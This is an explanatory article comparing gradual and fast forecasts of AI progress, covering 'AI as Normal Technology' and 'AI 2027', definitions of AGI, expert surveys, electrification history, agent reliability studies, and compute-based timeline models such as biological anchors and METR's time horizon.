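# Useful Tool or Transformative General Capability: Competing Forecasts of AI and Their Track Records

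## What the competing forecasts claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts estimate when computer systems will acquire particular abilities and how this will affect work, economies and societies. Governments, investors and students choosing a career rely on these forecasts, which differ widely. Some forecasters expect AI to improve work one field at a time, with the large effects spread over decades. Others expect systems that can do almost anything a skilled person can do, and think the economy will be transformed within a few years of their arrival.

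### Two forecasts from April 2025

The best-known statement of the gradual forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer science professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The title has misled many readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its big economic and social effects will take decades because firms, professions and regulators need that long to absorb it. They describe this as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. Narayanan rejects the label of sceptic. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he compared AI with electricity and the industrial revolutions.

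The best-known version of the fast forecast, *AI 2027*, came out the same month. It is a scenario that describes, with dates, how events might unfold, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. They expect progress to stay continuous but speed up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. They think this could well produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, within about a decade.

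In November 2025 the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought authors from both sides together to write down what they agreed on. The resulting article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides hold that AI is a normal technology only until strong AGI exists. Until then, when software takes over one task people move to another, and any step that still needs a human holds back the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Kokotajlo has since moved his expectations earlier.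 By November 2026 he expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI, in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The crux is where the last stretch of progress happens. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* draws the contrast well: in *AI 2027* a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation, inside its own laboratory, while on the normal technology view each advance needs feedback from real-world use, so the world sets the pace. The reply from the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects both halves of that second picture, the "speed limits" on progress and the slow diffusion. (Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, professions and households after its invention.)

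The two forecasts predict much the same things for the next few years, so it will be hard to settle the matter with early evidence. According to the joint essay, three of its authors spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none.

### Four questions in one

The debate over whether AI is a useful tool or a transformative technology combines four questions: how fast AI's capabilities will grow, how general they will become, whether AI will come to drive its own research, and how quickly society will change as a result.

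In February 2026, more than 100 experts wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that AI progress to 2030 could plateau, slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Progress in the ten months since has not looked like a plateau.

AI's uneven abilities complicate claims about its generality. Both camps in the Asterisk essay thought AI could match human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still, at the end of 2029, sometimes botch a request to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

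Whether AI drives its own research depends heavily on the definition. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in July 2026 and published in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a range of meanings for "recursive self-improvement". At the modest end, a model proposes small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which engineers have done with simpler software for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. People who use the term rarely specify which they mean, which may be why researchers disagree about whether it has already happened. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 26.2% said that it had and 35% put it between three and 25 years away, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează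 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

The speed of social change depends on the many people outside the laboratories who buy AI, regulate it, insure it or refuse to use it. A person can therefore consistently expect AI capabilities to advance quickly and society to change slowly. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, separated the two predictions in November 2026. He wrote that those who said AI would get much better very fast had clearly been right, and that this made the absence of the expected growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life more puzzling.

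Some evidence suggests that skill at predicting AI's technical progress does not carry over to predicting its social effects. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast what the world would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called his technical predictions eerily accurate and his social ones wrong even in direction, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded the point. Short-term accuracy also does not show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

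Put to the four questions one at a time, the positions look less like two camps.

- Narayanan agrees that capabilities are improving rapidly. He even agrees that AGI is "already here" if the term means the capacity to do a wide range of economically valuable tasks, though he thinks humanlike creativity remains a long way off. A company might automate its own research, in his view, without putting anyone suddenly out of work. He expects the economy to take a couple of decades to reorganise.
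- Kokotajlo and his colleagues answer yes four times, and the third yes carries most of the weight, since automated research is what brings generality and social change so soon.
- Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, splits his forecast in two in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then adds a "diffusion gap", the wait until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten years. Adding the two medians is crude, but it lands in the mid-2040s. How far AI will speed up its own development is, he says, one of the biggest blanks in his thinking.
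- Hanania answers yes on speed and is still waiting for evidence on society.

Alexander's forecast is the most instructive of these because readers would put him in the fast camp if they saw only the 2034 figure, but might not if they saw only the sum.

### What the terms mean

*Transformative AI* is defined solely by its effect on society, which must be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Narayanan expects AI's effect to be on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he too is forecasting transformative AI. He and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon it will come and who will stay in charge. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that leads to further inventions. This is a less demanding standard, and both camps expect AI to meet it.

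The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) quantifies the distinction between a useful tool and a transformative capability with a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by impact and puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040 and a combined 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10.

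*AGI* broadly means AI that matches skilled people at most non-physical work, but each forecaster sets a different threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, and that costs no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and put the date at 2050 if that happens. Cybernews used a much looser definition, under which a system must perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI in this sense already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years.

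The typical answers are about two decades apart, and the wording can explain much of that gap. A definition that requires "every occupation" isn't met until AI can do the hardest one, while a definition that requires "a wide range" lets strength in some fields make up for weakness in others. But the institute and Cybernews also asked different people, about five months apart in a year of rapid change, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the definition.

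AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, provides a cleaner test. Its surveys cover two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and *full automation of labour* (FAOL) as the point when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the forecast dates for the two milestones should be close.

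Researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades before the full automation of labour (FAOL). AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. In every earlier round, the gap was more than sixty years. The organisers assign the questions at random within the same pool of respondents, so differences between the people cannot explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. The FAOL question follows others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about a real job may make automation feel more distant. Or some respondents may ignore the instruction to consider only capability and instead predict when employers will actually replace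 everyone, which also depends on social change.

A forecast date for HLMI or AGI can't be interpreted without its definition, because the same abbreviation can be defined in different ways. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave two groups of researchers different definitions of HLMI. One group read that it means outperforming the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the other read the AI Impacts wording, which says "every task".

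### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In AI research, the best systems complete tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), though they still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can manage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and that independent mathematicians who also claimed credit had relied on AI too. Less than a year earlier, both camps in the Asterisk essay had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new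 science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, both camps underestimated the pace of progress. More than a billion people use AI, but its effects on the economy as a whole are still modest.

### Who forecasts, and what they stand to gain

AI researchers know the technology best, but Grace and colleagues point out that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The results also depend on who is sampled. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh found that 72 of the 170 people in an influential earlier poll came from a conference on AGI. Researchers who devote their careers to building general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early. The AI Impacts surveys probably lean the other way, because they recruit through academic publications, and staff at the leading companies now publish less.

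Superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy to protect and usually no stake in the industry. Most of them earned that reputation by forecasting elections and wars, where predicting continuity tends to be right. Economists have little to gain from either answer, but their models are based on earlier technologies. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that economists have mostly doubted that AI is eliminating jobs but are starting to take the possibility seriously.

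Both the writers who argue that change will be slow and those who warn that it will be fast have positions to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book planned for 2027. The AI Futures Project owes its prominence to a scenario titled "AI 2027". Much of the alarm about the near future comes from what Mother Jones calls a small world of safety nonprofits. One of them, the evaluation group METR, depends on AI companies for access to the models and staff it studies, and critics doubt that it can act as a check on those companies.

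PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* cites a 2024 survey in which 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of American adults, whose livelihoods are at stake, thought AI would be good for jobs. It adds that such optimism is to be expected from people who work on AI.

Company leaders have the clearest financial interest in their forecasts, since predicting imminent AGI helps them sell models and raise money. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the AGI era might be beginning, according to an Insider.gr report based on a Bloomberg article. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement suspects industry insiders of "talking your own book" when they predict faster growth than economists do. The suspicion is reasonable, but financial interest has been a poor predictor of who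 has been wrong about AI's capabilities so far. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public, who had far less money at stake, had underestimated progress the most.

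## The argument that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their argument concerns everything that has to happen after a model works and before it changes a workplace. They wrote in September 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis.

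### Methods, applications and adoption

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates three things that people often lump together as AI progress: methods (the models themselves), applications (the products companies build on them) and adoption (people and firms using the products). Each has its own timescale. The scheme comes from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new ideas and technologies spread through a population. Narayanan and Kapoor divide adoption into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and norms change to get the full benefit from it. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives each of these four stages its own measure and speed limits.

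| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) | Researchers crowding into the same few ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without the tool | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
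| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Slow adoption can also delay progress in AI methods, because developers often need to see how a product fails in use before they can improve it. Chess was an exception because AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, and it surpassed every human player after three hours of training, as Second Thoughts recounts. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to collect data on real roads before engineers could build the next. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work resembles driving. Much of what professionals know is secret or unwritten, and learning more about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

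Safety concerns slow adoption further where errors have serious consequences. The essay's example is a tool made by the medical-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to be the slowest stage, and their main historical evidence comes from factories. In a steam-powered factory, one massive engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried to replace the steam engine with an electric power source and leave everything else in place. In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published in July 2026, Narayanan said this "drop-in replacement" did not work.

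The right design was a small motor on each machine. Newport, in *On the Dynamo and Email*, stresses how long this took to become standard, though it now looks obvious. Shafts no longer dictated where machines had to stand, so engineers could arrange a factory around the flow of materials. *AI’s three stage revolution* adds that factories became lighter, airier and almost unlimited in size. Owners also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

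In 1990, the economist Paul David traced this process for electricity. Edison and Swan produced their electric lamps in 1879, and the first central power stations opened in 1881. By 1899, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Their share reached half around 1920, some forty years after the first power stations, and the large productivity gains began only then. When David was writing, computers were widespread, but economists could not see their effect in the productivity statistics. According to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, David suggested that such a delay may be normal for a general-purpose technology.

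These dates are an imperfect guide to AI's pace. Electricity needed about 18 years from the first power stations to reach 5% of factory power. In August 2024, when ChatGPT was less than two years old, a US study cited in the essay found that 40% of adults used generative AI, and that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. The two percentages measure different things, and one could date AI's start well before ChatGPT. Even so, early adoption seems to have been several times faster for AI. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the plant, whereas an office worker only has to open a website. The analogy is more convincing for the later stage of electrification, when good motors were available but owners still had to work out how to organise a factory around them.

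### Why AGI would not be a turning point

In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. This follows from the four stages, since a laboratory can complete only the first alone. A new drug designed by a superintelligent system would still need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan also rejects the comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach some capability would still have to do the slow work of putting it to use.

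In his keynote, he treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which automatically leads to the others. He accepts that a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, but in August 2026 he and Kapoor reported, based on two case studies, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

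Narayanan says his framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide likewise concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. These concessions are in some tension with the main argument. If the obstacles really lie outside the laboratory, in hospitals, courts and personnel departments, then a breakthrough inside it should make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem less sure of those obstacles than their main argument implies.

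### The gap between capability and reliability

Their research group at Princeton has directly measured one of the obstacles. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. An accuracy of 70% could mean that the agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm can safely hand over those tasks. Or it could mean that the agent has a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody has to check all its work.

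*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the researchers used only the 165 tasks in the benchmark's validation set. In τ-bench, the agent deals with customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

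Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked agents how confident they were in their results. They then calculated twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because rare catastrophic failures can be hard to see in an average.

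They measure how consistently an agent gets the same outcome on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many attempts, the first of the two 70% agents above would score 1 and the second 0.16.

According to Narayanan's keynote, accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Recent models are better at estimating their chances of success and break fewer rules, and most models cope well when tools fail. But many are still sensitive to the wording of a request, and agents that can solve a task often fail at it on another attempt. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

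The formula makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. An agent that fails a hard task on all five attempts gets a perfect consistency score. If its successor completes the task four times out of five, the score drops to 0.36, although almost any user would prefer the successor. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the formula defines consistency, and that part should close as models approach success on every attempt. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and no models released since the summer.

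The measurements do help explain which products have spread. Coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers review their output. An agent that handles refunds unattended has no reviewer, so a 90% success rate may be unacceptable. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that an agent can currently be any two of general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three.

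In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, debated in April 2025 how long the gap will last. Cotra suspected that models lack one or two key abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors, and could become reliable quickly once they acquire them. Narayanan thought a long wait was most likely but agreed that it was "not logically required".

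### How the essay's claims have fared

One of the essay's checkable claims was that AI's effect on real software engineering, as opposed to self-contained coding problems, was hard to measure but appeared modest. This claim was soon out of date. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* reports a survey of more than 300 software developers from the following winter, in which most described moving from writing code to instructing AI agents. Newport called the speed of the change "stunning". The survey also supports the essay's prediction that a growing share of human work would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

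The forecast about jobs has held up well so far. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the middle layer, which in software means coding and debugging. That layer was perhaps a third of the work before AI. People still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it.

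In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), they cite New York State's official layoff notices as evidence. In March 2025, the state added a checkbox to the notices for employers to disclose the role of AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. Companies may have reasons to leave the box blank, and the notices don't cover people a firm never hired. The filings are therefore better evidence against mass layoffs than against subtler effects on employment.

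Longer-run figures also favour the essay. DeLong notes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose jobs are broader. None of this evidence establishes that the outer layers will go on resisting automation, as the "won't" in the June essay's title predicts. Willison largely agrees with the essay, but he finds that AI already helps him with deciding and verifying.

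The evidence that safety slows adoption is mixed. The sepsis tool was a poor product with misleading internal test results, but it still spread widely. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017 without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has no authority over administrative software and many systems that support clinical decisions, according to Stanford Medicine (2025), and some tools change faster than researchers can complete a trial. Where the FDA does have authority, the number of AI systems it has approved has grown from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years, City Journal reports.

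Doctors have been more careful about letting AI make judgements. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Safety concerns seem to limit what people let AI decide more than which products hospitals buy.

The claim that AI must learn from real-world use has been least accurate in fields where a computer can check the answers. AI can improve at mathematics without being used by customers, and progress there has been faster than either camp expected. Narayanan now emphasises the difference between tasks with verifiable answers, at which he expects AI to keep improving, and tasks that call for creativity or judgement. This position is narrower than the claim that all AI progress is limited by the pace of real-world use, but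 it is easier to defend.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and that skilled human teams are already close to the limit. Alexander replied that there is no particular reason evolution would have brought human brains to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI. Tournaments can test the forecasting half of the prediction only if their rules specify how much AI the human teams may use. Otherwise, better AI raises both sides' scores, and the prediction becomes hard to refute.

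### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% three years after theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a tool matters less than how long people use it and what for. A personal computer also cost far more to try than a chatbot. They dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT gaining users faster than other services, because it includes social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and Spotify, which at first required an invitation. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled that number. Growth has since sped up, and more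 than a billion people now use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Use jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. This confirms that product design matters as much as capability, and it also shows that a supplier can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with one update. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion "slightly faster".

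A deeper objection is that AI could handle its own adoption. Factories had to reorganise around electric motors, but Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI might fit itself to existing jobs. Start-ups and lightly regulated countries might also adopt it early and outcompete everyone else. Narayanan replies that people also expected electricity to be a drop-in replacement, and that a better model cannot by itself rewrite regulations or supply a profession's unwritten knowledge. His reply is more convincing for established firms than for new ones, which have no old way of working to replace.

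Cotra wants to know where the first drastic consequences of AI will appear, so she thinks it is a mistake to focus on the slowest adopters, who determine only when AI takes over the last job. AI companies might use their systems almost entirely for further AI research, so that the rest of the world sees little change for a while and then a great deal at once. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

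The argument that AI will be adopted slowly provides little reassurance about deliberate harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted the normal technology view of jobs but not of dangers such as cyberattacks. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agreed that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Their argument about safety relies instead on society's ability to build up its defences.

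Finally, critics can ask whether anything could prove the thesis wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reduce it to the statement that a long causal chain connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, which gives people many chances to shape those effects. They call this "a very weak claim" and admit that many readers find it almost tautological. They decline to describe what 2035 or 2045 will look like. They also offer the thesis partly as advice, so they could blame a faster outcome on people who ignored it. Narayanan told Cotra that we are heading towards a world where companies must rely on AI for strategy to stay competitive, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions whether such a world should be called "normal".

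Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the claim seems trivial only to people who share their outlook, and that those who expect superintelligence soon reject it. Narayanan considers a single yes-or-no question too narrow and wants to use human judgement to test whole worldviews against a range of indicators. That is a fair answer about the causal chain, but "decades" is a prediction about speed, which events can contradict.

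### What would count against the view

Strong AGI within ten years would settle the matter, but in the debate with Cotra, Narayanan named some earlier signs:

- Developers could produce a real-world skill entirely or mostly in the laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A general personal assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it, without special preparation. He said in April 2025 that overcoming the barriers to this within one or two years, "even for one application", would significantly change his assessment. The inconsistent results on GAIA suggest that models had not managed it by mid-2026.
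- An agent could do such work reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell. He would find this "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- AI companies could begin to defer to their own systems across broad areas, letting them act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He called this "really strong evidence" that would change his views on much of the debate.

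Of the four stages, Narayanan's forecast depends most on adaptation, which he said in July 2026 takes decades and had not really started, even in software engineering. Another test of the forecast is therefore whether large, long-established companies have reorganised themselves around AI by the early 2030s. If they have, he will have been wrong about that stage.

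## Models that calculate when AI will match human work

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to date their forecast. Forecasters who expect AI to match human work much sooner have built models that produce a date. Each model takes a quantity that has grown steadily, sets the level at which AI would be able to do the work, and calculates how long the quantity will take to reach that level. The dates are for when AI will be able to do the work, not when employers will use it.

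### Biological anchors

The landmark model of the early 2020s is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, who later debated Narayanan. To count as transformative AI (TAI) by Cotra's demanding standard, AI would have to raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated computation as the main bottleneck. She therefore estimated when somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train such an AI.

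Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Developers can build more capable models by buying more computation or by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. Epoch AI combines the two in *effective compute*, which it defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A company that finds a way to reach the same ability with a third of the computation has in effect tripled its hardware.

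The anchors are guesses, based on biology, about how much computation is enough. One is the amount a human brain performs while a person grows up. Another, far higher, is the amount all animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra spread 90% of the weight over several anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times what GPT-3 needed.

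The date then follows by division:

years = log(computation required ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra ran the calculation over a wide range of requirements and growth rates. The median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, better AI does not speed up the research that produces it. Tom Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including some in AI research, so research gets faster and effective compute grows faster still. Investment also rises as AI becomes more useful. Davidson includes a counteracting assumption from growth economics, that ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep increasing just to maintain the pace.

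Davidson focused on how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute, which would take ten years at the model's original growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year. With feedback and rising investment, the model's median was three years.

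Alexander reports that adding the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

### Why the dates now look too late

Alexander thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. Progress since 2020 has come from enormous data centres, and effective compute has proved a sensible way to measure it. But he no longer finds an AGI date in the 2050s plausible, and Cotra had moved the date to 2040 by 2022. Davidson's feedback loop cannot explain why progress outpaced the forecasts, because AI had barely begun to accelerate AI research at the time.

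In a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, John Crox concluded that the problem was the growth rate. He compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra. Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. They did not foresee that developers would train models for longer. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was 200%. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold.

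An error in the growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date because it compounds every year. Growing from 10²³ to 10³⁵ takes 30 years at 2.5-fold a year, which gives 2050, but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold, which gives about 2032. The real models let growth rates change over time and consider many possible requirements, but this simple version shows how largely sound premises led to a date that now looks some twenty years late. Davidson's model is similarly sensitive. Replacing its original growth rates with Epoch's moves its date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Adding the assumption that the AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is hard to verify, moves the date to late 2028.

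Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on. Her main evidence was a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, because matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

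This input remains uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the required computation halves every six to eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included improvements made after the initial training, and found that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Anyone who reruns Cotra's division today must choose between figures that differ by a factor of five or more.

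None of this has proved the 2052 date wrong, since growth of 20–30% a year is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Holden Karnofsky defended the report on different grounds in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued that the method was useful for narrowing the range of reasonable dates. It has done fairly well at that, because before ChatGPT existed it gave sceptics a reason to take dates within a few decades seriously.

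### METR's time horizon

Effective compute measures what goes into an AI model, and nobody knows how much of it human-level work requires. METR instead measures what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

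METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. It takes nine minutes to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, though researchers estimated it for 21 tasks.

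Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a computer scored the results. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to every model's successes and failures:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit determines *h*, the horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

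The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, the formula implies a 99% horizon roughly 200 times shorter than the 50% one. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short. By this arithmetic, though, a model can have a horizon of many hours and still be too unreliable to leave alone with customers.

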